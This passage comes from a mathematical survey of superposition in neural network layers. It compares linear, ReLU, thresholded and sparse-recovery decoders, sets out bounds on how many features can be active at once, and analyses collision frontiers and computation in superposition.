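This result does not depend on the density $p$. A feature that has the value 1 when present has variance $p(1-p)$. With 16,384 such features in 768 dimensions, lowering $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces the total variance from about 1,475 to 16.4. The best linear readout leaves 95.3% of the variance unexplained in both cases, which is 1,405 at the higher density and 15.6 at the lower. The absolute error falls by a factor of 90 only because the total variance does. In each reading, the signal has variance $M_{ii}^2\sigma^2$ and the cross-talk has variance $\sigma^2\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}^2$, so a lower density shrinks both by the same factor. Elhage and colleagues likewise note that the solution of their linear toy model does not depend on how sparse the features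 are.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest overcomplete dictionary stores two features in one dimension. Let $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$, and let each feature independently equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Shi and colleagues analyze this *antipodal pair* with two decoders. One is the best linear readout. The other applies a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU) to each of the tied readings $h$ and $-h$, keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero.

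| Features present | Probability | $h$ | Best linear estimate of $f_1$ | ReLU readings of both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | $p$ | (0, 0) |
| only the first | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | $p + \tfrac12$ | (1, 0) |
| only the second | $p(1-p)$ | −1 | $p - \tfrac12$ | (0, 1) |
| both | $p^2$ | 0 | $p$ | (0, 0) |

The covariance of $f_1$ and $h$ is $p(1-p)$, and the variance of $h$ is $2p(1-p)$. The $R^2$ of the best linear estimate is the squared correlation between them, which is therefore ½ at every $p$, in agreement with $m/d$.

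The ReLU readings are wrong only when both features are present. Each feature then has a squared error of 1, with probability $p^2$, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is 0.89 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.99 at $p = 0.01$. It falls to ½ at $p = \tfrac13$, and for denser features the linear readout is better. For sparse features, no decoder could improve much on the ReLU. The only ambiguous activation is $h = 0$, where the best estimate of $f_1$ is the probability that both features are present given $h = 0$. Using that estimate at $p = 0.1$ lowers the mean squared error from 0.0100 to 0.0099.

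A network could instead give the whole dimension to the first feature and always output zero for the second. This has a total error of $p$, against $2p^2$ for the antipodal pair with ReLU readings, so sharing the dimension is better when $p < \tfrac12$. Shi and colleagues point out that this baseline improves if the network outputs the dropped feature's mean instead of zero. Its error is then $p(1-p)$, and sharing is better only when $p < \tfrac13$. The best linear readout of the antipodal pair also has a total error of $p(1-p)$, because it misses half the variance of each feature, so storing the second feature doesn't reduce the error when the readout is linear.

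### Errors of order $p$ and order $p^2$

Why can't the linear readout take advantage of low density? Suppose it estimates $f_1$ as $a h$, leaving out the constant, which hardly matters when $p$ is small. On inputs with only the first feature, the estimate is $a$ and should be 1. On inputs with only the second feature, it is $-a$ and should be 0. Both kinds of input have a probability of about $p$, so the expected squared error is roughly

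$$p(1-a)^2 + p a^2.$$

A smaller $a$ reduces the cross-talk but loses signal, and a larger $a$ does the opposite. The factor $p$ multiplies both terms, so the best compromise is $a = \tfrac12$ at every density, and the error is $p/2$. The ReLU avoids this compromise because it can pass the reading 1 unchanged and still replace −1 with 0. The only remaining errors come from collisions, in which two different lists of feature values produce the same activation. The linear readout makes an error whenever one feature is active, while the ReLU can make one only when two are active at once, which has probability $p^2$ if the features are independent.

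The same comparison holds for $2m$ features in $m$ dimensions if we place one antipodal pair on each axis. Each feature overlaps with only one other, so the ReLU's $R^2$ for it is still $1 - p/(1-p)$, however many other features are active. With 10,000 features in 5,000 dimensions and $p = 0.001$, about ten features are active on each input, and the ReLU explains 99.9% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout explains half.

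Elhage and colleagues explained the advantage for other arrangements by grouping inputs according to how many features are active. If only feature $i$ is active, with value 1, the tied reading of an absent feature $j$ is the overlap $w_j^\top w_i$. With a linear readout, every overlap adds its square to the error, whereas a ReLU readout sets negative readings to zero, so only positive overlaps add error. When several features are active, negative overlaps cause error even with a ReLU, because they also lower the readings of features that are present.

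The step from $p$ to $p^2$ is less general than the antipodal pair suggests. It requires a geometry in which the nonlinearity removes all the cross-talk from a single active feature. It also assumes that features activate independently, since correlated features can be active together with probability far above $p^2$. And if every feature overlaps with thousands of others, interference can be frequent even when any given pair is rarely active together.

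The ReLU's advantage in these examples also relies on feature values never being negative. In the antipodal pair, a value of −1 for the first feature would look exactly like a value of 1 for the second. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, studied features whose values are positive or negative with equal probability, and replaced the ReLU with an odd power such as the cube. Cubing keeps a reading of 1 at 1 but turns a reading of 0.1 into 0.001, so it suppresses small cross-talk of either sign. (It also distorts the signal, since a value of ½ becomes ⅛.)

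They compare how much variance the readouts recover. A tied linear readout recovers at most $m$ times the variance of one feature, again a share $m/d$ of the total. If there are more than $m^3$ features and the density is below about $1/m^3$, the best dictionary for a cubic readout recovers a share of order $m^3/d$. The gain disappears for dense features. When the non-zero values follow a suitably regular bell-shaped distribution, the total variance recovered is at most a constant times $m$ at any density, and a linear readout achieves this up to the constant when features are always active. The bounds do not determine how much variance can be recovered at intermediate densities, and the numerical experiments of Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, with 6,000 features in 10 and 15 dimensions, did not settle the question.

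### Three directions in a plane

The three directions at 120 degrees have pairwise overlaps of −½, so a ReLU removes all the cross-talk when only one feature is active. If only the first feature is active, with value $t > 0$, the tied readings are $(t, -\tfrac t2, -\tfrac t2)$, and the ReLU recovers the exact values $(t, 0, 0)$.

With the first two features present at value 1, the readings are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1)$ and the ReLU returns $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$. The output is nonzero for the right features, but at half their true values. When the two values differ, the weaker feature can be lost. For example, values of 1 and 0.4 give readings of 0.8 and −0.1, and the ReLU sets the second reading to zero.

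When all three features are present at value 1, the activation is the same as for an empty input, so neither a ReLU nor any other decoder can tell the two inputs apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) points out that if at most two of the three features can be present and their values are never negative, each activation corresponds to only one list of feature values.

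The half-strength readings are therefore a fault of the ReLU readout, and the activation still contains the correct values. When at most two features are present, we can recover these values by subtracting the lowest of the three tied readings from each reading and multiplying the results by ⅔. For example, the readings $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1)$ become the correct values $(1, 1, 0)$. This works because it compares the readings with one another, while a ReLU treats each one separately. Iterative inference extends the idea to large dictionaries.

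Even without this correction, the ReLU does well when features are sparse. If each feature independently has value 1 with probability $p$, two present features cause a total squared error of ½ and three cause an error of 3. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 3p^2(1-p) + 3p^3 = \tfrac32 p^2(1+p).$$

The ReLU explains 94% of the variance at $p = 0.1$ and 99.5% at $p = 0.01$, while the best linear readout explains two thirds at both densities.

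### What a negative bias adds, and what it costs

A ReLU alone removes only negative cross-talk, and a large dictionary cannot have only negative overlaps. At most $2m$ directions in $m$ dimensions can have overlaps that are all zero or negative, and the antipodal pairs on the axes already reach that number. With more features, some pairs must overlap positively. The usual remedy is to add a negative constant, the *bias*, to each reading before applying the ReLU:

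$$\hat f_i = \operatorname{ReLU}(w_i^\top h + b_i), \qquad b_i < 0.$$

Positive cross-talk smaller than $|b_i|$ then falls below zero, and the ReLU removes it.

In a regular pentagon, for example, if one feature is present at value 1, its two neighbours read 0.309 and the other two features read −0.809. The table gives the total squared error over all five features for this input, assuming the features are sparse enough that we can ignore the constant in the linear estimate.

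| Readout | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| tied linear | 1.50 |
| best linear | 0.60 |
| ReLU, no bias | 0.19 |
| ReLU, bias −0.206 | 0.06 |
| ReLU, bias −0.309, output multiplied by 1.447 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the two large negative readings, and the bias reduces the two small positive ones, but the bias also lowers the reading of the feature that is present. Without rescaling the output, the best compromise is a bias of −0.206, which removes only part of the cross-talk. A bias of −0.309 removes all of it and lowers the true signal to 0.691. Multiplying by 1.447 restores the signal to 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a network can build this factor into its weights, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

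Rescaling cannot undo the bias for every feature value. In the pentagon, a feature at half strength gives a reading of 0.5. The bias lowers this to 0.191, and rescaling raises it to only 0.276. A feature at 0.309 or below is read as zero. Rescaling also amplifies noise in the nonzero readings.

When every present feature has the value 1, we can choose the bias without having to worry about weak signals. For independent features of this kind, Ivanitskiy and colleagues use

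$$b_i = -\tfrac12 - p\sum_{j\neq i} w_i^\top w_j.$$

The first term places the threshold midway between the readings of an absent and a present feature, and the second cancels the average cross-talk on feature $i$. The readout then identifies every feature correctly as long as the cross-talk on each one stays within ½ of its average, and doubling the output restores the scale. Their analysis excludes small non-zero values, and Borobia and colleagues need a similar restriction for linear classifiers. If a present feature can be arbitrarily close to zero, no fixed threshold can leave a safe margin between presence and absence.

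### What a failed linear probe shows

A linear probe fitted by least squares to the antipodal pair has an $R^2$ of ½, even when the features are sparse enough for two ReLUs to recover both almost perfectly. Prieto and colleagues call this *non-linear superposition*, meaning that some decoder recovers the feature to within the chosen tolerance but no linear decoder does. A low score on a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing. In a layer with 16,384 independent features of equal variance in 768 dimensions, the best possible linear probes have an average $R^2$ of only 0.047, even though every feature is fully present.

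The result also depends on the probe's task. Borobia and colleagues distinguish reconstructing a feature's value from detecting its presence, which only requires a linear score to fall on the correct side of a threshold. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) likewise treats features as detectable when some threshold separates the readings of active features from those of inactive ones.

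For the antipodal pair, the rule "the first feature is present if $h > \tfrac12$" gives no false positives, and it misses the feature only when the second is also present, which happens in a fraction $p$ of its occurrences. With three directions at 120 degrees, if at most two features are active at value 1, the tied reading is at least ½ for a present feature and at most 0 for an absent one. A threshold of ¼ therefore makes no mistakes, even though a linear readout along the same direction explains only two thirds of the feature's variance.

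A probe's failure to detect a feature does not prove that the feature is absent. Suppose two features share the same direction in one dimension, and the first has the value 1 when present while the second has the value 2. Each combination of features then gives a different activation: 0, 1, 2 or 3. The first feature is present at 1 and 3 and absent at 0 and 2, so no single threshold can detect it, and the best linear estimate explains only a fifth of its variance. A decoder that checks whether the activation is odd makes no errors. This code is fragile because it depends on exact feature values, but it shows that a linear classifier can fail without any collision. Borobia and colleagues make the same point about larger dictionaries, where the obstacle to a linear classifier is usually a weighted average of several activations rather than two inputs with the same activation.

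A low $R^2$ shows that no linear readout can recover the feature's value accurately on inputs like those tested, provided that the probe had enough data to find the best direction. A score of exactly zero would be more informative, because a feature that has a non-zero direction and is uncorrelated with all the others must covary with the activation, so the best linear probe explains some of its variance. However, noise or a small sample can hide a small positive score, and correlations between features can cancel the covariance. To show that the information is missing altogether, one has to show that inputs with and without the feature produce the same activations, as the full and empty patterns do in the 120-degree arrangement.

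## How many features can be active at once?

A layer with 768 dimensions and 16,384 features can have about two, about ten, or more than a hundred features active at once, depending on how we read the activation, how accurate the readings must be, and whether they must be right on every input or only on most. To compare these cases, we use one dictionary of random unit directions with $m = 768$ and $d = 16{,}384$, no remainder $\xi$, and the value 1 for every active feature. The published results give formulas and growth rates. The figures for this dictionary are calculations from those formulas, not published measurements.

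### A guarantee from the largest overlap

Under a tied readout, $k$ active features can raise the reading of an absent one to at most $k\mu$, where $\mu$ is the coherence. A present feature has only $k-1$ companions to lower its reading, so

$$\text{present: } w_i^\top h \ge 1 - (k-1)\mu, \qquad \text{absent: } w_i^\top h \le k\mu.$$

A single threshold separates present from absent features if the first bound is above the second. That requires $(2k-1)\mu < 1$, or

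$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac1\mu\right).$$

The largest overlap $\mu$ in the random dictionary is about 0.21, so $\tfrac12(1 + 1/\mu)$ is about 2.9 and the guarantee covers up to two active features. Borobia and colleagues fix the threshold at ½ and allow for noise that shifts each reading by up to $\nu$. Their condition is $k\mu + \nu < \tfrac12$, which also allows at most two active features when there is no noise. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that when $k < \tfrac12(1 + 1/\mu)$, their method also recovers the feature values exactly, by minimizing the sum of their absolute values.

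A better dictionary would not help much. The Welch bound for this shape is 0.035, so even for a dictionary that reached it, the guarantee would cover only 14 active features. When $d$ is much larger than $m$, the guarantee covers at most about $\tfrac12\sqrt m$ active features.

The guarantee is cautious because it has to hold for every input, including rare bad ones. There are about $3 \times 10^{15}$ ways to choose four features other than a given one. Roughly two in a trillion of these choices push the given feature's reading above ½ even though it is absent. An average feature therefore has several thousand bad choices, but an input drawn at random would almost never contain one.

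### What happens on a typical input

Suppose instead that the $k$ active features are a random selection. The cross-talk on an absent feature is then a sum of $k$ independent overlaps, each with mean 0 and variance $1/m$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{k/m}$. If we treat the sum as normally distributed, an absent feature has a reading above ½ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac12\sqrt{m/k}\right),$$

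where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Multiplying by the number of absent features gives the expected number of false detections on one input. A present feature goes undetected when its companions lower its reading by more than ½, and the same approximation gives the expected number of misses.

| Active features $k$ | Standard deviation of cross-talk | False detections per input | Missed features per input |
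|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.000005 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.00002 |
| 13 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 16 | 0.015 |
| 40 | 0.23 | 230 | 0.5 |

Errors rise steeply as more features become active. With ten active features, about nine in ten inputs have no errors. With forty, the readout still finds nearly every feature that is present, but false detections outnumber correct ones by almost six to one because so many features are absent and each could be falsely detected.

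A simple rule follows from the inequality $\Phi(-t) \le e^{-t^2/2}$. With $t = \tfrac12\sqrt{m/k}$, the expected number of false detections is at most $d\,e^{-m/(8k)}$, and this is below 1 when

$$k < \frac{m}{8 \ln d}.$$

For this dictionary, the inequality gives a limit of 9.9. This is slightly too low, since the expected number of false detections reaches 1 only at $k = 13$. But the inequality has the right form, with a limit nearly proportional to $m$, while the limit from coherence grows only as $\sqrt m$.

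The calculation holds $k$ fixed. If the features are active independently with a density of 0.0006, the average is still ten per input, but some inputs have fifteen or twenty. The expected number of false detections then rises from 0.1 to about 0.7 per input, and most of them occur on inputs with unusually many active features. The average number of active features therefore does not determine how well a threshold will work.

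Borobia and colleagues prove a formal version for random dictionaries with $d = m^2$. For large $m$, a threshold of ½ recovers a random support exactly with probability at least $1 - m^{-10}$, as long as $k$ is below an unspecified constant times $m/\ln m$. The probability is over the choice of both the dictionary and the support, so the theorem does not guarantee recovery for a particular trained dictionary, whose overlaps may be less favourable.

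In simulations of dictionaries with 65,536 features in 256 dimensions, the readout with a threshold of ½ recovered the whole support in at least 95% of trials for up to two active features. The limit was one active feature with a threshold of 0.4 and four with a threshold of 0.6. The normal approximation gives the same three limits. A higher threshold helps because it removes false detections among many thousands of absent features but adds misses among only a few present ones. In the dictionary with 16,384 features, raising the threshold from ½ to 0.6 at $k = 10$ reduces the expected number of errors per input from about 0.1 to 0.002.

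The readings are inaccurate even when every detection is correct. In the simulation with two active features and a threshold of ½, the readings had a root-mean-square error of 0.088, almost exactly the lower limit for any unit-gain linear readout.

### One linear map for every input

Garg and colleagues consider a stricter problem. They look for a dictionary $W$ and a linear readout $V$ that together satisfy

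$$\max_i \left|(V^\top W f)_i - f_i\right| < \varepsilon$$

for every $f$ that has at most $k$ non-zero values, all between −1 and 1. Both matrices are free to choose, but they must work for all such inputs. How wide does the layer have to be?

Their upper bound comes from a tied readout of a random dictionary. If every overlap is smaller than $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features produce less than $k \cdot \varepsilon/k = \varepsilon$ of cross-talk. Random directions have overlaps this small once $m$ is of order

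$$\frac{k^2 \ln d}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The constant in the proof is 4. For 16,384 features and an error below ½, the construction therefore needs about 620 dimensions when $k = 2$ and about 1,400 when $k = 3$, so 768 dimensions are again enough for only two active features. When $k = 10$, it needs about 15,500 dimensions, almost one per feature. For fixed $k$ and $\varepsilon$, however, the number of features $d$ can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions $m$.

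The lower bound shows that no choice of $W$ and $V$ can do much better. The required width is at least of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{d}{k}$$

for a fixed error $\varepsilon$. The proof looks at the cross-talk weights $M = V^\top W$ and works by contradiction.

1. With only feature $i$ active, the reading must be close to 1, so every diagonal entry of $M$ is within $\varepsilon$ of 1.
2. Suppose that some row has $2k$ off-diagonal entries larger than $\varepsilon/k$ in absolute size. At least $k$ of them have the same sign. Activating those $k$ features together produces cross-talk above $\varepsilon$, so no row can have that many large entries.
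3. The rank of $M$ is at most $m$. A theorem of Noga Alon's gives a minimum rank for a square matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere. If $m$ is too small, every group of about $d/(4k+1)$ features must therefore contain a pair with a weight above $\varepsilon/k$.
4. Now draw a graph with one point per feature and a line between each such pair. Turán's theorem says how many lines a graph must have if every group of a given size contains one. Here it forces some row of $M$ to have $2k$ large entries, which contradicts step 2.

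The theorem requires $\varepsilon > \sqrt5\, k^{3/2}/\sqrt d$. For 16,384 features and an error of ½, the condition holds up to $k = 9$. Garg and colleagues consider it harmless because they have in mind $k$ of at most order $\log d$. The theorem also leaves a constant unspecified, so it gives the growth with $k$ but no exact limit for a 768-dimensional layer.

The same paper proves that the required width also grows at least quadratically when features whose values are 0 or 1 are detected with a separate threshold for each, provided that $k < \sqrt d$. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function to each reading doesn't avoid this bound, because any such readout that detects a feature also gives a threshold on the original linear score that detects it. A threshold can handle ten active features in the random dictionary because failures on rare supports are allowed there. When it must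 succeed on every support, the required width is again close to quadratic in $k$.

### Solving for the active features together

The decoder of Donoho and Elad solves for all the feature values at once:

$$\text{minimize } \sum_i |\hat f_i| \quad \text{subject to } W\hat f = h.$$

Knowing the sign of the feature values makes them easier to recover. With the three directions at 120 degrees, if the first two features are present at value 1, the lists of feature values that reproduce the activation are $(1+c,\, 1+c,\, c)$ for any number $c$. If feature values are never negative, then $c \ge 0$, and the total size is smallest at $c = 0$, which is the correct answer. If they can be negative, $c = -1$ gives $(0, 0, -1)$, which is smaller in total size but wrong.

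Candès, Romberg and Tao, in *Robust uncertainty principles* (2006), and Donoho, in *Compressed sensing* (2006), laid the foundations for guarantees about this decoder. As Shi and colleagues summarize the results, it recovers every list with at most $k$ non-zero values exactly, at a width of order

$$k \log\frac{d}{k},$$

if the dictionary has the *restricted isometry property*. This means that $W$ nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse list:

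$$(1-\delta)\,\|f\|^2 \le \|Wf\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\,\|f\|^2$$

for some small $\delta$. One consequence is easy to see. If two lists with $k$ non-zero values gave the same activation, their difference would have at most $2k$ non-zero values, and $W$ would send it to zero. The left inequality, applied to lists of that size, rules this out. Recovery by minimizing the sum takes a stronger version of the property, with a small enough $\delta$.

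The property can hold for far more active features than the coherence guarantees, because overlaps of opposite sign partly cancel. For 20 directions in the random dictionary, the coherence alone guarantees only that $\|Wf\|^2$ is within 4.0 of $\|f\|^2 = 1$, which is too loose to be useful. For a typical set of 20, $\|Wf\|^2$ lies between about 0.70 and 1.35. Random dictionaries of sufficient width have the property with high probability, but a trained dictionary need not have it, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to a language model.

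The constants in uniform guarantees of this kind are usually too loose to give a useful number for a real layer. A sharper result for typical inputs is the Donoho–Tanner threshold, named after David Donoho and Jared Tanner. For a large random dictionary and a random support, minimizing the sum almost always succeeds below the threshold and almost always fails above it. For non-negative features, the threshold is

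$$\frac km = \max_{z \ge 0}\; \frac{1 - \tfrac dm\, g(z)}{1 + z^2 - g(z)}, \qquad g(z) = (1+z^2)\,\Phi(-z) - z\,\varphi(z),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. If values can have either sign, $2g$ replaces $g$. With 768 dimensions for 16,384 features, $m/d$ is 0.047. The formula then gives $k/m \approx 0.185$ for non-negative features, or about 142 active features. For features of either sign it gives 0.152, or about 116. A guarantee that covers every support at once has a lower limit.

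No decoder can recover every list when $k$ exceeds $m/2$, which is 384 here, because some pairs of lists then produce the same activation. Up to that limit, any $2k$ of the random directions are linearly independent, so different lists always produce different activations. An exhaustive search could then find the right list in principle, but it would be infeasible in practice even at much smaller $k$. The $m/2$ limit assumes no noise. With a remainder $\xi$, a decoder can at best find approximate values.

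### Why the answers do not conflict

| Decoder | What it must get right | Inputs | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| a threshold for each tied reading | which features are present | every support | 2 guaranteed |
| a threshold of ½ for each tied reading | which features are present, with 0.1 false detections expected | random supports | 10 |
| tied linear readout | every value to within ½ | every list with values in [−1, 1] | 2 guaranteed |
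| smallest sum, non-negative values | every value exactly | random supports | 142 |
| exhaustive search | every value exactly | every list | 384 |

The answers differ because they assume different supports and decoders. With separate thresholds, considering random supports instead of every support raises the number of features that can be active at once from two to ten, and changes its growth from roughly $\sqrt m$ to roughly $m/\ln d$. On random supports, replacing the separate thresholds with a decoder that compares features raises the number to 142.

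The error criterion has an equally large effect. If the readings had to be exact, the tied readout would fail with even one active feature. Shi and colleagues therefore organize their survey by decoder and state the error criterion and allowed inputs for each guarantee. A claim that a layer "can hold" a certain number of active features means little without all three.

### The limit for one feature in a given dictionary

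Borobia and colleagues show that solving a linear programme gives the number of features that can be active before no affine rule can detect a given feature in a given dictionary. A linear programme is a type of optimization problem that computers can solve exactly and efficiently. An affine rule compares $v^\top h$ with a threshold for some direction $v$, so the result covers every linear classifier and not only the tied readout.

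Suppose that every feature value is 0 or 1. The activations with at most $k$ active features form two groups, those with feature $i$ present and those with it absent. The score $v^\top h$ of a weighted average of activations is the weighted average of their scores, so if some weighted average of the first group equals some weighted average of the second, no affine rule can classify every activation correctly. Otherwise, some affine rule can.

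A coincidence of this kind corresponds to a way of building $w_i$ from the other directions, $w_i = \sum_{j \ne i} z_j w_j$. Moving the negative coefficients to the left side gives

$$w_i + \sum_{z_j < 0} |z_j|\, w_j \;=\; \sum_{z_j > 0} z_j\, w_j.$$

The left side is an average of activations with feature $i$ present, and the right side is an average with it absent. The coefficients on each side must add up to at most $k$, counting 1 for feature $i$, and none can be larger than 1. The *collision frontier* of feature $i$ is the smallest $k$ for which this is possible, with fractions allowed:

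$$\kappa_i = \min_z \; \max\left(\sum_{z_j > 0} z_j,\;\; 1 + \sum_{z_j < 0} |z_j|\right) \quad \text{subject to } \sum_{j \ne i} z_j w_j = w_i,\;\; |z_j| \le 1.$$

An affine rule can detect the feature for supports of every size up to $k$ exactly when $\kappa_i > k$. If no $z$ meets the conditions, the frontier is infinite.

For the three directions at 120 degrees, the only solution for the first feature is $w_1 = -w_2 - w_3$. The first sum is 0 and the second expression is $1 + 2 = 3$, so $\kappa_1 = 3$. A rule exists for up to two active features but not for three, because having all three features active produces the same activation as having none active.

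The regular pentagon fails earlier and in a less obvious way. If its directions are numbered in order around the circle, the best solution gives weights of 0.809 to the neighbours $w_2$ and $w_5$ and −0.309 to the far directions $w_3$ and $w_4$. So $\kappa_1 = 1.618$, and no affine rule works once two features can be active. Four inputs are enough to prove this. Two contain feature 1, and their activations, $w_1 + w_3$ and $w_1 + w_4$, average to $0.191\,w_1$. The other two, which don't contain it, are the empty input and the one with activation $w_2 + w_5 = 0.618\,w_1$. Mixing their activations in proportions of 0.691 to 0.309 also gives $0.191\,w_1$. Yet all 16 inputs with at most two active features have different activations, so a nonlinear decoder could identify each of them. Borobia and colleagues note that such a proof never needs more than $m + 2$ inputs, and anyone can check it from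 the dictionary without trusting the program that found it.

The restriction to 0 and 1 is stronger than necessary, but active features need some minimum value, since no threshold has a safe margin for a feature that can be arbitrarily weak. With active values between $\alpha$ and 1, the programme becomes

$$\kappa_i(\alpha) = \min_z \; \max\left(\alpha\sum_{z_j > 0} z_j,\;\; 1 + \alpha\sum_{z_j < 0} |z_j|\right), \qquad |z_j| \le \tfrac1\alpha,$$

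with the same condition that $\sum_{j \ne i} z_j w_j = w_i$. In the 120-degree arrangement, $\alpha = \tfrac12$ lowers the frontier from 3 to 2. An input with values (½, ½, ½) has the same activation as an empty one, as before. But the average of $(\tfrac12, 1, 0)$ and $(\tfrac12, 0, 1)$ is also $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, so two active features are now enough to defeat every affine rule. Nothing else about the distribution of values affects the frontier, including how often the weakest values occur, because the frontier describes a worst case.

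Leverage puts a ceiling on the frontier. The shortest $z$ that reproduces $w_i$ has squared length $h_i/(1-h_i)$, so a feature with little leverage is easy to build from the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of its $d - 1$ coefficients add up to at most $\sqrt{d-1}$ times that length. Therefore

$$\kappa_i \le 1 + \sqrt{\frac{(d-1)\,h_i}{1-h_i}} \qquad \text{if } h_i \le \tfrac12.$$

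The condition $h_i \le \tfrac12$ keeps every coefficient within the limit of 1. Borobia and colleagues stated the bound without this condition in an earlier version, and they give a counterexample to that statement with three directions in a plane.

Since the leverages average $m/d$, at least one feature has leverage no greater than $m/d$. For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the lowest frontier is therefore at most 29.4 for any choice of directions. With 30 active features, there is some feature that no affine rule can read correctly on every input. For much larger $d$, the upper bound is close to $1 + \sqrt m$, so the number of dimensions needed grows quadratically with the number of active features, as in the theorem of Garg and colleagues. This bound lacks their logarithmic factors but has an explicit constant.

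A high leverage doesn't guarantee a high frontier. With two copies of each coordinate axis, every leverage is ½ but every frontier is 1, because each feature has a duplicate. Random dictionaries do much better. With twice as many features as dimensions, the lowest frontiers that Borobia and colleagues computed were about 3.2 in 50 dimensions and 8.9 in 400, which is close to growth in proportion to $\sqrt m$. At the larger size, an affine rule for each feature works on every input with up to eight active features, while the coherence guarantee covers only about two. (Frontiers in trained dictionaries are a separate matter.)

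### When the readings feed another layer

Each layer of a network computes new features from the old ones, and an error that is harmless in one reading of a feature can grow when the network combines thousands of readings.

Suppose the random dictionary has ten active features, and the next layer writes all 16,384 tied readings along a new set of random directions. The ten active features have readings near 1, whose squares add up to about 10. The other 16,374 readings should be 0 but are off by about 0.11 each, so their squares add up to about 213. When we read a feature from the new activation, the cross-talk has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{223/768} \approx 0.54$, almost five times the 0.11 in the previous layer. If a threshold first sets the readings of inactive features to 0 and those of active features to 1, the cross-talk in the next layer is again about 0.11.

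A layer with a few hundred neurons cannot give each of 16,384 features its own threshold, so the features must also share the neurons that clean up the errors. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical models of computation in superposition*, construct networks that clean up errors with shared neurons while computing logical ANDs of pairs of features. In the basic construction, each ReLU neuron receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active only when at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons that receive both features of a pair gives an estimate of their AND. Other active features sometimes activate the same neurons, which leaves a small error in every estimate.

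For deeper networks, they alternate these computing layers with correction layers that push each reading back towards 0 or 1. The correction works only if the incoming error is small enough. As Borobia and colleagues restate the results for a fixed $k$ and without logarithmic factors, a computing layer leaves an error of about $m^{-1/2}$, and a correction layer tolerates an error of up to about $m^{1/4}/d^{1/2}$. The two fit together when

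$$m^{-1/2} \lesssim \frac{m^{1/4}}{d^{1/2}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d \lesssim m^{3/2}.$$

This limit applies to one construction, and others might do better. It is also far below the exponential number of features that a layer can store if they are read only once. According to Shi and colleagues, the deep version works on all but a negligible fraction of allowed inputs, but the published argument is only a proof sketch.

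Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the complexity of neural computation in superposition*, recover the exact 0s and 1s after each stage, so error doesn't accumulate however many stages there are. Their networks compute $d'$ pairwise ANDs with about $\sqrt{d'}\log d'$ neurons when at most two features are active, so the number of computed features can grow almost as fast as $m^2$. Allowing up to $k$ active features makes the construction larger by a factor of about $k2^k\log d$. They also prove that a network design that can compute any list of $d'$ ANDs, given suitable parameters, needs on the order of $d' \log d'$ bits of parameters. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision for each weight, this requires a width of at least about $\sqrt{d' \log d'}$. Storing $d'$ features without computing anything from them takes a width of only order $\log d'$ when a bounded number are active.

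One construction reaches $m^{3/2}$ features and the other nearly $m^2$. Borobia and colleagues attribute the difference to the readings, since the first construction passes approximate values from layer to layer and the second restores exact ones. Shi and colleagues object that this cannot be the whole explanation, because a threshold makes a reading exact if its error is below ½ on every input. They point out that the tasks also differ. Adler and Shavit require one design that can compute any requested list of ANDs, whereas Hänni and colleagues build networks for a given computation. The tolerance calculation explains where the exponent 3/2 comes from in the first construction, but it does not establish that approximate readings must limit a network to $m^{3/2}$ features.

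## When does training prefer overlap to dropping features?

The limits on active features apply to a fixed dictionary. Training can also shrink a feature's direction to zero. The network then loses that feature, but the others no longer get cross-talk from it. Elhage and colleagues studied this tradeoff in their toy model.

The input is a list of $d$ independent feature values. Each value is 0 with probability $1-p$ and otherwise a random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, $h = Wf$, and rebuilds it with the same matrix:

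$$\hat f = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b).$$

Training adjusts the dictionary $W$ and the biases $b$ to minimize

$$L = \mathbb{E} \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2,$$

where the *importance* $I_i$ is a fixed weight on errors in feature $i$. The directions can have any length in this model. A length near 0 means that the network has left the feature out, and a length near 1 means that it stores the feature at about full strength.

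### The two costs

Without the ReLU, and with the best constant added to each output, the loss for features of equal variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$L = \sigma^2 \sum_i I_i \Big[\underbrace{(1 - \|w_i\|^2)^2}_{\text{feature left out}} + \underbrace{\textstyle\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i^\top w_j)^2}_{\text{interference}}\Big].$$

Density affects only $\sigma^2$, which multiplies both losses. At every density, the best linear network stores the $m$ most important features along perpendicular directions and drops the rest.

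With the ReLU, the two costs depend on density in different ways. If only feature $i$ is active, with value $t$, the loss is

$$I_i\left(t - \operatorname{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 t + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} I_j \operatorname{ReLU}\!\left((w_i^\top w_j)\,t + b_j\right)^2.$$

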